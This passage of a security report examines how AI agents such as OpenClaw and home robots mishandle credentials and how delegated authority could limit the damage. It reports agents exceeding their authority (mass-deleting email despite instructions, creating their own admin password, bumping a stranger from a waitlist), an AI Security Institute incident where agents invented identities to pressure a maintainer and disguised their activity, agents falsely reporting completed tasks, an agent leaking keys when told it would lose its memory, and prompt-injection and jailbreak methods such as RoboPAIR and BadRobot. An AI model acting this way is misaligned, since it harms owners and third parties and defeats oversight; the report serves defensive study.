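An agent's files remain on the disk even when its panel is closed and its software is up to date. ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's computer emergency response team, summarises a report by the security company Hudson Rock on infostealers, malware that searches an infected computer for secrets and sends them to a criminal. Hudson Rock found that infostealers can take OpenClaw's configuration files and identity data, including encryption keys, as well as passwords saved in the browser. A configuration file is an attractive target because it can hold the keys to many services. Cisco had already reported that OpenClaw leaked keys and credentials in plain text, according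 to LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026). LLRX also quotes the project's documentation, which calls OpenClaw "a product and an experiment".

### Malicious skills

Kaspersky reports that attackers published more than 230 malicious add-ons on the skill registry ClawHub and on GitHub between 27 January and 1 February 2026, and that users downloaded them thousands of times. The add-ons posed as trading bots, financial assistants and similar tools, and came with extensive documentation. Their installation guides included a step to run a supposed authentication utility that was actually an infostealer.

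The infostealer took browser passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets from the whole computer. An owner who had given the agent only a $100 card could lose a bank login that the agent had never used. Kaspersky advises running OpenClaw on a spare computer with throwaway messaging accounts, which limits what a malicious skill can steal.

Estimates of how many skills are dangerous differ as widely as the exposure counts. ESET scanned skills and blocked about 0.4% of them as malicious. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 skills contained at least one vulnerability. Cisco counted mistakes that an attacker might exploit, most of them presumably made by honest programmers. Someone choosing a skill for a robot should worry about both malicious code and exploitable mistakes, but a malware scan addresses only malicious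 code.

Checking a skill before installing it may not be enough either. *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), from the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains login standards, describes tools that behaved harmlessly at first and later changed to take data. Its examples are demonstrations by security researchers, who extracted login keys and configuration files from two widely used AI applications.

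Sometimes an agent is installed on a computer without the owner choosing it. Krebs on Security describes an attack in January on Cline, an AI coding assistant, which began with a prompt injection in a bug report that another AI agent read. The attack put a rogue copy of OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers. The victims had installed what looked like a normal update from a supplier they trusted.

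### Manipulating an agent that has a valid credential

Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry that involved no break-in. Fry, who published the results in a video, built an agent called Cass on OpenClaw with the software engineer Brendan Maginnis. They gave it email, social media accounts and a payment card for about two weeks.

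Cass overstepped on small jobs. When asked to report a pothole in Greenwich, it filed a complaint and also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament, signing the letter with Fry's name. When asked to buy 50 paperclips, it failed anti-bot checks and ran up more than $100 in AI charges. The team later had it run a novelty mug shop and threatened to delete it unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. It emailed a newspaper's technology editor and pitched the Science Museum, but made no sales.

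The leak happened separately, in a WhatsApp group. Fry joined from a second phone number, posing as an engineer named George, and the team warned Cass not to share sensitive information with him. As George, she claimed that Cass was about to lose its memory and could recover it only by disclosing everything. According to an engineer on the project, Cass handed over its service keys, usernames and passwords, then posted them on a public website.

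The demonstration shows that a direct instruction to keep secrets from a named person can fail against a simple story. It involved only one agent, so it doesn't show how often such a trick works. Fry's team also built the agent, chose how to pressure it and played the attacker, whereas a real stranger would first have had to get into the group.

Maginnis blamed a combination of private data, internet access and instructions from people the agent should not trust. Krebs on Security credits the programmer Simon Willison with a very similar list, the "lethal trifecta". The agent in the prescription household has all three, because it reads the owner's medical orders, sends messages and receives email from strangers. Without any one of them, it could not do part of the errand.

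*Agents of Chaos*, a larger study described in The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, found the same weakness. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate six OpenClaw agents on isolated machines. One agent refused a stranger's direct request for a Social Security number, but forwarded the entire email containing it when the same person asked for the email. Another noticed a faked name in one chat channel because the account number didn't match, but accepted the same name in a new private channel.

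One-time codes may not help, because an agent that reads its owner's messages may be able to read the codes too. The AI browser Comet followed hidden instructions and leaked a user's one-time password, according to OECD's *Agent AI Causes Data Breach by Leaking Sensitive User Information* (2026), another AI-generated summary.

The best evidence that an agent can protect its secrets comes from *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026). Irarrázaval invited the public to email his OpenClaw agent and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. The agent had a few lines of extra rules and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection. Irarrázaval says he now worries less about prompt injection.

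Those emails were not independent attempts; if they had been, the true success rate would probably be below one in 2,000. The agent wrote in its memory that the volume of email suggested a security exercise, and obvious attacks made it more suspicious of later emails in the same batch until Irarrázaval changed the set-up. He had also told it not to reply, so the attackers could hardly hold a conversation with it.

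That last point may explain much of the difference from Fry's result. The choice of model also matters. Kaspersky reports that Matvey Kukuy, who runs the company Archestra.AI, used a single email to obtain a private key from a computer running OpenClaw. But Opus 4.6 was one of the two models used in *Agents of Chaos*, so a strong model is probably not enough once strangers can keep talking to it.

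### Agents that exceed their authority without an attacker

Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security reports that the agent began mass-deleting her email anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Other people can be harmed too. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent for a place in a morning class. The agent reportedly removed a stranger from the waiting list and could not undo this when he asked. The story seems to depend on the owner's account, so it deserves some caution.

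An agent may also end up with more credentials than anyone gave it, so a list of those its owner granted may not include all the ones it holds. Furze, in *Claude “Hacked” My Website (But It Didn’t Go Rogue)*, describes a coding agent that used the sessions already open on his computer to enter his website's administrator account, where it created a new password for itself with full permissions. If an owner then changed only the main password, the agent's password might still work.

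The most serious cases come from laboratories. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that during one evaluation in July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

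Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI considers the deception a by-product of pursuing the task. But AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters on purpose. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. AISI cannot say how far the agent understood that the people were real. The rate of ten in 122 therefore does not indicate how often a household's agent would do the same.

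The fake identities still matter for credential management because no owner had issued them. One agent also left behind accounts that later agents found and reused. Revoking every credential the operators had granted would not have closed those accounts.

Anthropic found a much lower share when it reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The models had been told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected. One model recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on, another reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped by itself. AISI and Anthropic used different tests and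 counted different things, so their figures can't be used to compare the risk. Both also set tasks that involved breaking into something, which are very different from everyday errands such as collecting a prescription.

### What the logs can establish

The table lists the evidence an investigator might find. Much of the table is inferred from how each kind of misuse works, because few owners have published their logs.

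| What happened | Records at the pharmacy, bank or other service | Records on the agent's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from storage or the control panel | A valid login or token, perhaps from an unfamiliar address, but from the usual one if the intruder works through the agent | Connections to the panel, if the runtime logs them; traces of an infostealer in security software, if it noticed |
| A malicious skill | The same as for theft | The skill's name, version and installation time, and perhaps an unexpected outgoing connection |
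| Manipulation of the agent | A valid login from the usual computer, then an action the owner did not want | The stranger's message, followed by the agent's tool call |
| An agent exceeding its authority | A valid login from the usual computer, then an action the owner did not want | The owner's request and the tool calls, with no outsider's message in between |

A pharmacy or bank cannot tell the last two apart. The record on the agent's computer can distinguish them, but only if the runtime kept it in full and nobody altered it. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent reported that it had dealt with a confidential email, but it had only reset the local mail program, and the email was still in the inbox. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* describes a test by the company LayerX in which six AI browser agents handed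 over login details and then reported that they had completed their objective. AISI's agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless.

AISI discovered its incident because general security monitoring, which the agent did not control, flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. The alert came on 28 July, three days after the behaviour started, and staff then took about an hour to stop all the runs.

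The OpenID Foundation argues that the problem starts earlier, when a person shares a credential with an agent. Once the agent logs in as that person, every audit log records its acts under that person's name, and an investigator cannot tell which of them was responsible. The Foundation's members report that some insurers let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, and that private equity firms let AI assistants read deal documents with a partner's login.

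Shared credentials also weaken the tools that detect stolen accounts. Rate limits and alarms for unusual behaviour are designed for credentials that each belong to one actor with steady habits. If the household's agent checks the pharmacy account at three in the morning, much faster than a person could, the pharmacy can either block it or start treating such behaviour as normal. If the pharmacy treats it as normal, a thief who does the same will look normal too.

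The claim about "every audit log" is probably too strong. An agent may use a different browser or network address from its owner, and the runtime's records may show which of them acted. But the pharmacy can't see those records, and the owner, who can, may have an interest in what they show. Owners could blame the agent for purchases they made themselves, and the bank would struggle to prove otherwise. The Foundation reports its members' observations without measuring how common the practice is, and it develops some of the standards it recommends, but its reasoning does not depend on either.

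Its remedy is delegated authority, with log entries that name the agent, the person who authorised it, the particular grant and the context. The pharmacy could then see that the agent placed the order, but not whether a stranger had prompted it to. An investigator would still need the record of messages and tool calls.

### What carries over to a robot

Most findings about the OpenClaw runtime apply directly to robots that use it, because it has the same control panel, configuration file and skill registry whether it manages a calendar or a Unitree G1 robot. An intruder who takes over the panel gets the robot's tools as well as the accounts. There is no count of how many exposed installations were connected to robots, but there were probably very few.

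Actions are also hard to attribute when a robot uses its owner's credentials. If a robot enters its owner's code into a smart lock, the lock records the owner. The robot may provide better evidence than a software agent, because its camera images and joint records could show that it was standing at the door. But an attacker with root access to the robot could change those records, so they would need to be stored elsewhere.

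OpenClaw's documentation, as quoted by Futurism, assumes "one trusted operator boundary" for each agent. A home robot that takes spoken requests hears the whole family, their visitors and people on the pavement, so it doesn't meet that assumption even in normal use.

Fry and the *Agents of Chaos* researchers sent text, so it is only an inference that a stranger could manipulate a robot as easily as Fry manipulated Cass. A visitor could certainly tell a robot the same kind of story aloud, but injection through microphones and cameras needs separate evidence. The laboratory incidents are even weaker evidence, because they show only that an agent can invent identities under unusual conditions. They give little reason to expect an agent to give a pharmacist an invented identity.

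The incident with Yue's inbox is a closer comparison because she had given an ordinary agent an ordinary task. Her messages did not stop it, and she regained control only because the computer was within reach. If a robot halfway to the pharmacy ignores its owner's text to stop, the owner may have no computer nearby from which to regain control.

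## Giving the agent limited authority instead of the person's identity

An owner who can't be sure of stopping the agent should give it less to misuse. For each credential, the prescription household can withhold it from the agent, keep it in a separate program that uses it on the agent's behalf, or ask the service to issue the agent its own grant of limited authority.

### Withholding a credential, or hiding it from the model

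An agent can often do its job with less access than it seems to need. It needs the pharmacy's notice that the medicine is ready, but not the rest of the mailbox. The owner can forward the pharmacy's messages to the agent's own address, much as Hansson gave his agent its own account. Someone who takes over the agent can then read about the prescription but can't use the mailbox to reset the owner's passwords. The robot also doesn't need the door code if the owner unlocks the door from a phone when the robot gets home.

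When the agent does need to use a secret, a credential broker can hold it. The agent sends a request, such as to pay the pharmacy $14, and the broker adds the card number after the request has left the agent runtime, so the number never enters the prompt or the agent's memory. NemoClaw separates the agent from its credentials this way. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* mentions another example, a skill from CoinFello that lets agents make cryptocurrency transactions without accessing the user's private keys.

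The broker has to be out of the agent's reach. An OpenClaw agent that can run commands with its owner's permissions could open the files of a broker running under the same account, so the broker should run under a separate account or, better, on another computer. The broker also should not type the password into a browser that the agent controls, because the agent would then have the session token.

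A broker that only hides secrets does little against a misled agent, which can still use it to pay the wrong person. The broker needs its own rules about which sites it contacts, how much it spends and how often. Even with good rules, it logs in as the owner, so the pharmacy still can't tell the agent from the owner. A broker is probably still the best choice for the many services that offer nothing better.

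### How OAuth token exchange works

OAuth is a standard that lets people give an app access to something like their calendar without sharing their password. The person logs in to the calendar service and approves the request, and the app receives an access token. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) calls this consent process the main way for consumer agents to receive delegated authority.

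An extension called token exchange, published as RFC 8693, lets a token record that one party is acting for another. If the household's agent runs on a computer at home, the exchange could go like this:

1. The owner logs in to the pharmacy and approves the agent. The pharmacy's authorization server, which issues its tokens, gives the agent a token whose `sub` (subject) claim names the owner. A `may_act` claim can name the agent as a party allowed to act for the owner.
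2. The agent obtains a second token that proves its own identity.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorization server. The owner's is the subject token and the agent's is the actor token. The request also states which service the agent wants to use and what it wants to do there.
4. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and current, that the agent may act for this owner, and that the owner's approval covers the request.
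5. The server issues a new token. Its `sub` claim still names the owner, and its `act` (actor) claim names the agent.
6. The pharmacy checks the new token whenever the agent makes a request, and can record both names in its log.

When the agent sends the robot to collect the medicine, it can repeat the exchange with the robot as the actor. The new `act` claim names the robot and contains a nested `act` claim naming the agent. The standard requires services to base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only.

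The actor token is optional. If a developer leaves it out, the server may issue a token that names only the owner, which amounts to impersonation. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that its product "supports RFC 8693" even if its tokens don't name the agent, so a buyer should ask to see the claims in an actual token.

South considers current OAuth methods adequate when an agent works within one organisation's systems while the user is present, but less so when it works across companies or unattended. Both conditions apply to the errand. South also warns that agents that operate websites through a browser bypass these controls altogether. If the pharmacy offers only a website, the household has to go back to using a login.

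### A 45-minute grant for one prescription

Suppose that the pharmacy does support delegation, and that the order is ready and costs $14. The robot could carry this grant:

| Part of the grant | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The owner | The pharmacy knows whose prescription it is |
| Actor | The robot, sent by the household's agent | The log separates the robot's acts from the owner's |
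| Audience | This pharmacy | Other services refuse the token |
| Scope | Collect one numbered order and pay at most $20 | The robot can't order anything else or read the owner's history |
| Expiry | 45 minutes after issue | An old copy is worthless |
| Key | The robot's hardware key | A copy doesn't work on another machine |

An ordinary OAuth scope is just a label, such as "collect". To include an order number and a dollar limit, the pharmacy would need OAuth's more detailed format (Rich Authorization Requests) or an equivalent rule in its own system.

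The token should last long enough for the robot to walk to the shop and wait in a queue. The robot doesn't need it on the way home, so 45 minutes is fairly generous for a shop ten minutes away. If the token expires before the robot is served, the robot has to get a new grant or leave without the medicine. OAuth also has refresh tokens, which let a program get new access tokens without asking the person again. Storing one on the robot would defeat the purpose of the short expiry, so the home computer should keep any refresh token.

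Anyone who copies an ordinary bearer token can use it, and binding the token to a key prevents this. With a method called DPoP, the token identifies a public key, and the robot signs each request with the matching private key. Mutual TLS does much the same with a certificate on the connection. Neither standard requires special hardware, but a security chip that never releases the private key makes the binding much stronger. An attacker with root access still couldn't copy the key, though they could probably use the chip to sign requests for as long as they controlled the robot.

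Each hand-over should also narrow the authority. The home agent might be allowed to pay for any order that is ready today, while the robot gets permission for only one of them. Token exchange records the hand-over, but as Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out, recording a chain of delegation does not narrow anything. The authorization server has to do that. Muruaga gives a rule for combining two scopes:

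S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the forbidden combinations of actions. Combining two scopes keeps only the permissions found in both, but keeps every prohibition found in either. Two token formats, macaroons and Biscuit, build this narrowing into the token, so any holder can add restrictions but nobody can remove them.

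*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, argues that forbidding further delegation entirely backfires. A program that can't delegate will share its secret with another program or relay that program's requests, and either way the log no longer shows who acted. A hardware key makes sharing harder, but it doesn't prevent relaying.

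Revoking the grant should also cancel any tokens derived from it. But if the pharmacy's systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, they will accept a cancelled token until it expires, which could be up to 45 minutes after the grant is revoked.

| What the thief has | What they could do at the pharmacy | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the grant, but no access to the robot's key | Nothing | It never works |
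| Control of the robot during the errand, through root access or by carrying it off | Collect the one order and spend up to $20 | When the pharmacy acts on a revocation, or after 45 minutes |
| The pharmacy password | Read the owner's prescriptions, order more, change the delivery address and use a saved card, if the website allows these and asks for no second proof | When the owner changes the password and the pharmacy ends open sessions |

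A thief could still take a medicine the owner needs that day, but the grant doesn't let them collect more next month or see the owner's medical history.

### Why a valid grant does not prevent a confused deputy

Even if the grant works perfectly, the stranger outside the pharmacy could still use a sign to persuade the robot to hand over the medicine, because the robot doesn't need a token to do that. The grant limits what the robot can get from the pharmacy, but not what it does with the medicine afterwards.

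A similar problem can arise with tokens if the robot carries more than one. Suppose it also has a grant to collect a neighbour's prescription, and someone entitled only to the owner's medicine persuades it to fetch both. Each token is valid and bound to the right robot. Gallo (2026) explains in *Proof-of-Continuity* that key binding proves who may present a token but doesn't show that the current request justifies using it. The classic confused deputy was a compiler that could write to a protected directory. A user who had no right to alter the billing file named it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

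Gallo proposes that every step must prove that it follows from the previous step and carries no more authority. If Cᵢ is the set of permissions at step i, then Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ. A program may hold permissions from several requests but must never merge them. A request that began with permission to collect the owner's order could then never use the neighbour's permission. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the links between steps, and Gallo leaves the cryptography for creating those links to a separate design.

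The idea seems right for ordinary services but harder to apply to a language model, because the runtime can't reliably determine whether the sign or the owner's request led to the next tool call. If it attributes the call to the owner's request, handing over the medicine looks legitimate.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends checking every tool call against two records. One shows who delegated authority to whom, and the other shows where the content behind the call came from. The second record might stop the robot from obeying the sign, if the runtime can keep it accurately. The review also lists limiting the total effect of many small actions as a major unresolved problem. For example, an agent could make twenty $20 purchases, each of them permitted.

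### What current agent software provides

Developers can't assume that an agent framework includes any of this. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, judged systems by whether they keep the agent within its delegated authority even when an attacker controls everything the model writes. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task needs.

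The researchers first built a typical runtime, in which every component shares one broad token and the model decides what is permitted. Given that design, it unsurprisingly failed against all four threats, so their examination of real frameworks is more informative. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorization specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the researchers' eight requirements, though none of the three is presented as an authorization system. MCP met some of the requirements, with short-lived tokens that work on only one server, but it has no way to narrow authority when one agent delegates to another. The study did not cover OpenClaw.

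They then checked nine standards and token formats against the same requirements. SPIFFE, which appears several times in the results, gives programs cryptographic identities and replaces their keys automatically.

| Requirement | Can provide it directly |
|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Narrowing at each hand-over | Macaroons, Biscuit |
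| Tokens tied to their holder | DPoP, mutual TLS, SPIFFE |
| Short lifetimes | OAuth 2.1, OpenID Connect, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Automatic key replacement | SPIFFE |
| Prompt revocation | None, though five do so in part |
| A complete, tamper-evident log | None, though five contribute to one |
| Decisions made outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

These ratings are the researchers' own reading of the specifications, and another of their tables rates the same version of MCP differently on key replacement, revocation and logging. The differences don't affect the main conclusion that a developer has to combine several standards, because no row of the comparison comes close to covering everything.

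Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines to show that an agent can be given limited authority. The broker checks every tool call and issues a narrower, short-lived token at each hand-over. It blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 under a shared token. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is not a reason to leave out such a check.

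Some of these numbers are less impressive than they look. Randomly forged tokens should fail against any sound signature scheme, and the researchers chose the 8,100 figure when they built the simulation. The broker blocks a confused deputy only when the misuse falls outside the grant, so a misled agent can still take the remaining 1.5 actions. The tests used no live model, and the code is not public. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.

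Servers can be insecure even when the specification is good. In a measurement study of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% exposed tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth servers tested in the study had at least one flaw.

### Authority that depends on earlier actions

Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. For example, a hijacked agent that may read its owner's medical email and send messages can send the diagnosis to a stranger without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain, therefore tracks what the agent has done in a session. A gateway outside the model checks each proposed action against a list of forbidden combinations, which may be pairs or longer sequences. The gateway also checks the agent's identity, its scope and spending limits, whether the request belongs to this session, whether it needs approval, whether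 the log is working, and whether the action fits the declared task.

Muruaga tested the list on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. The list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. With one pair missing from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Of 510 attacks meant to cause direct harm, 60.4% succeeded even with the full list, mostly because they needed only one permitted action.

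A second test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, the success rate fell from 75–100% to zero for data theft, from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment. Most of the 18 attacks that still worked used the same type of action as the user's own task.

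The protection lowered the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 13.9 percentage points under the strict settings, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human could approve blocked actions. Muruaga is an independent researcher who tested his own design, but he has published the code and data, so others can check the results.

For a household, the main weakness is that the list of past actions covers only one session. An OpenClaw-style agent runs for weeks and keeps its own notes, so it could read a prescription in one session and send it out in the next. A household would probably want the list to last as long as the agent's notes. The idea also extends to robots, although Muruaga didn't test any. An owner could forbid the agent from opening the front door in any session in which it has read a message from an unknown sender. This would block some legitimate visitors, but that may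 be acceptable for a front door.

### Proving that some human is involved

A delegated grant names a particular person. Proof-of-human schemes establish something different, namely that an anonymous but real person is somewhere behind a request.

The best-known example comes from World, formerly Worldcoin, an identity network that Sam Altman co-founded. World scans people's irises and issues each person one World ID. In March 2026 it launched AgentKit, which lets a verified person delegate to an agent. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that World later opened the system to users of OpenClaw and several other agents.

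*World AgentKit*, documentation from the search company Exa, describes how Exa checks these proofs. The owner first uses a verified World ID to register the agent's cryptocurrency wallet in a public registry. When the agent asks for a free search, Exa sends a challenge, and the agent signs it with the wallet's private key. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet to find an anonymous number for the person who registered it, and counts that person's use. Each person gets 100 free requests a month for each of two services, however many agents they run.

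AgentKit is well suited to enforcing per-person limits. World's own demonstration offered 500 hats to agents, limited to one per verified human, so people could not get extra hats by running extra agents.

A valid proof shows that the wallet's private key signed a challenge and that a verified person once registered the wallet. It doesn't show that this person knows about the present request or agreed to it. Browserbase rents out web browsers for agents to use, and its *AgentKit quickstart* has developers put the private key in a setting that the agent's program reads. Someone who copies the key could presumably pass as human-backed too. Browserbase checks the proof only when a session starts. The pharmacy needs to know whose prescription the robot may collect, and the proof doesn't show that.

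World says it has verified nearly 18 million people in more than 160 countries, but Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that it has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. The Defiant notes that Kenya's High Court ruled World's collection of biometric data there illegal and that Spain ordered the company to delete iris scans. An owner would have to weigh this before giving an iris scan to get a robot better treatment from websites.

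A robot can also use World ID to check the people it meets. The Next Web's *World ID and peaqOS bring privacy-preserving human verification to robots and machines* (2026) describes an integration with peaqOS, software that gives machines their own identities and connects them to services. In its example, a patient uses World's phone app to prove they are human when they order a medicine. A pharmacist does the same before loading the robot, and the patient does so again on delivery. The robot opens its compartment only if both of the patient's proofs come from the same World ID. These are zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact without revealing the information behind it, so the robot never learns the patient's name.

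The article reads like company material and reports no trial. If the system works as described, it improves on a pickup code, which a thief can overhear. But the pharmacist's proof shows only that the person loading the robot is human, not that they are a licensed pharmacist. The patient's proof links two uses of an app, which may not show that the app's user is at the robot. Someone elsewhere could approve the request while a thief waits by the compartment.

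Several groups want agents and robots to have registered identities as well. Vouched, an identity company, has given KYA-OS to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), whose *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* describes it as an identity and delegation layer for MCP. W3C's *Proposed Group* (2026) records an April proposal for a community group on an agent registry. Base's *Agent registration* describes a public registry that services can use to check that a request comes from the agent it names. The registry is based on the ERC-8004 standard. According to The Defiant, the number of agents using that standard grew from 337 to nearly 130,000 in the first months of 2026.

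A registered identity would help a pharmacy recognise the same robot on its next visit and block it after misuse, but it would give little indication of whether the robot is safe to deal with. Bucci and colleagues compare an agent's identifier to the serial number of a car that has just hit someone, when the victim mostly wants to know who was responsible. A malicious owner can also abandon one agent and start another. Registration therefore helps most when the entry leads to an accountable person or company.

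### Presence checks that a robot might pass

Many services ask for a touch on a security key or a tap on a phone before they allow an important action. WebAuthn, the web standard behind security keys and passkeys, separates two tests. The user presence test gives only a yes or no, typically based on whether something touched the key, and doesn't identify anyone. User verification requires a PIN, a fingerprint or another biometric check on the device. The key signs the two results as separate flags, and a website can require both.

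A robot in the same room as the key could probably pass the presence test. This is inferred from how the test works, and there appears to be no published demonstration of a humanoid approving its own agent's request. But phone makers already use machines to tap touchscreens during testing, and pressing a key on a desk looks easier than much of what humanoids do now.

User verification is harder for a robot to imitate than a tap, but how much harder depends on the method. The robot may know the PIN because its camera saw the owner enter it or because the owner typed it into the chat. A fingerprint or face check would stop a robot that can only press buttons, unless the owner has already unlocked the phone and the app accepts a tap.

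Neither test shows that the owner understood what they were approving. A website can include the details of a purchase in the data that the key signs, but many security keys have no screen to show them. The owner then has to trust what the computer displays, and the agent may control that computer.

### Where approvals should go

Approval requests should go to a device that the robot can't touch and the agent can't operate. A phone in the owner's pocket would work if the agent can't read or answer its notifications. A tablet on the kitchen counter is unsuitable because the robot could touch it. The chat where the owner gives the agent orders is also unsuitable, because anyone who stole that chat session could approve their own requests.

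The approval request should come from the party or device that will enforce the owner's answer, such as the bank, the pharmacy, the lock or a broker, because an agent that writes its own request may describe the action wrongly, by mistake or because someone has misled it. The owner should see the exact action, amount and recipient, and then pass a fresh fingerprint or face check. If the device uses a PIN, the owner should enter it out of the robot's view.

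The approval should work only once. Muruaga's system ties each approval to the exact action, its details and the session, so the agent can't reuse consent for a $14 payment to make one for $180. Approving one request also shouldn't raise the general limit.

These safeguards are useless if people get too many approval requests. Bucci and colleagues describe owners who at first consider each request, then click OK without thinking, and finally grant broad permissions to stop the interruptions. South expects people to face thousands of requests as agents multiply. The household can avoid most of them by approving the 45-minute grant once, before the robot leaves, and having the agent ask again only if it needs to do something the grant doesn't cover.

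To decide which actions need approval, Muruaga uses a score:

I(a) = w_ρ·ρ(a) + w_β·Bl(a) + w_σ·Se(a)

ρ measures how irreversible the action is, Bl how much it could affect, and Se how sensitive the data is. Each runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight w, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers an approval request. A weighted sum can go wrong for robots. Suppose that an action is completely irreversible (1.0) but scores only 0.1 on the other two measures. With equal weights its total is 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 would let it through. A household should probably require approval for any seriously irreversible action, whatever its total score.

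The system should treat silence as a refusal. If the pharmacy offers a $180 substitute and the owner doesn't answer a request to approve it, the robot comes home without the medicine, and the owner can call the pharmacist.

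## Protecting the agent from instructions it sees, hears or was trained on

Narrow grants and separate approvals limit what a misled agent can do with its owner's authority, but they don't stop anyone from misleading it. A user can jailbreak the model, which means persuading it to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A third party can put instructions where the robot will see or hear them. A supplier can train a hidden trigger, known as a backdoor, into the model.

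| Attack | Who carries it out | Who must be near the robot | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Someone who can already give the robot orders | Nobody, if orders arrive through a chat app | Harmful actions that the model would otherwise refuse |
| Instructions in the surroundings | A stranger with a sign, a label or a voice | A speaker has to be in earshot, but a sign can be left hours earlier | Use of the owner's authority and the robot's body, without any account or password |
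| Hidden trigger | Whoever trained or tuned part of the model | Nobody during training, but the trigger must later reach the robot's input | A harmful action chosen in advance, from a robot that otherwise behaves normally |

Liu and colleagues class a backdoor as a supply-chain attack even if someone later triggers it by speaking to the robot. This classification is useful because an owner who filters the microphone input still has a compromised model.

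### Jailbreaks, from 2024 to newer models

Earlier jailbreaks had mostly made chatbots write forbidden text, but in 2024 two projects showed that jailbreaks could also make robots act. RoboPAIR automates the search for a jailbreak prompt. Robey and colleagues tested it on Nvidia's Dolphins driving model, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal that used GPT-4o as its planner, and a Unitree Go2 robot dog that used GPT-3.5. Its success rate often reached 100%.

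BadRobot, by Zhang and colleagues, describes three attack techniques. A contextual jailbreak sets up a situation in which a harmful act seems acceptable. Conceptual deception describes the act in terms that hide the harm. Safety misalignment exploits models that refuse in words but issue the command anyway. A refusal in an agent's chat log therefore doesn't prove that the robot stayed still.

Those experiments used models that are now old. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer one, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, which Google made for robots. The test used 590 images of scenes that a robot or a self-driving car might face, each paired with one harmful and one harmless instruction. The model had to answer "okay" or "deny". It accepted about 12% of the harmful instructions without any jailbreak.

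With a jailbreak, the result depended heavily on the set of images. The table shows how often the two strongest attacks succeeded with no defence, with a safety prompt from Google, and with RoboGuard, which checks the robot's plan against safety rules adapted to its surroundings.

| Image set | Conceptual deception: no defence | Google prompt | RoboGuard | RoboPAIR: no defence | Google prompt | RoboGuard |
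|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID (robot arms) | 37% | 31% | 37% | 17% | 9% | 15% |
| RoboVQA (long tasks) | 96% | 100% | 96% | 78% | 76% | 53% |
| RH20T (tasks involving contact) | 99% | 100% | 99% | 69% | 68% | 46% |
| Robo2VLM (robot arms) | 29% | 8% | 29% | 25% | 12% | 24% |
| PhysicalAI-AV (driving) | 98% | 100% | 98% | 70% | 82% | 46% |
| RJB-Instructions (made for the benchmark) | 94% | 93% | 94% | 81% | 76% | 31% |

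BadRobot's other two techniques did worse, at between 1% and 47% without a defence.

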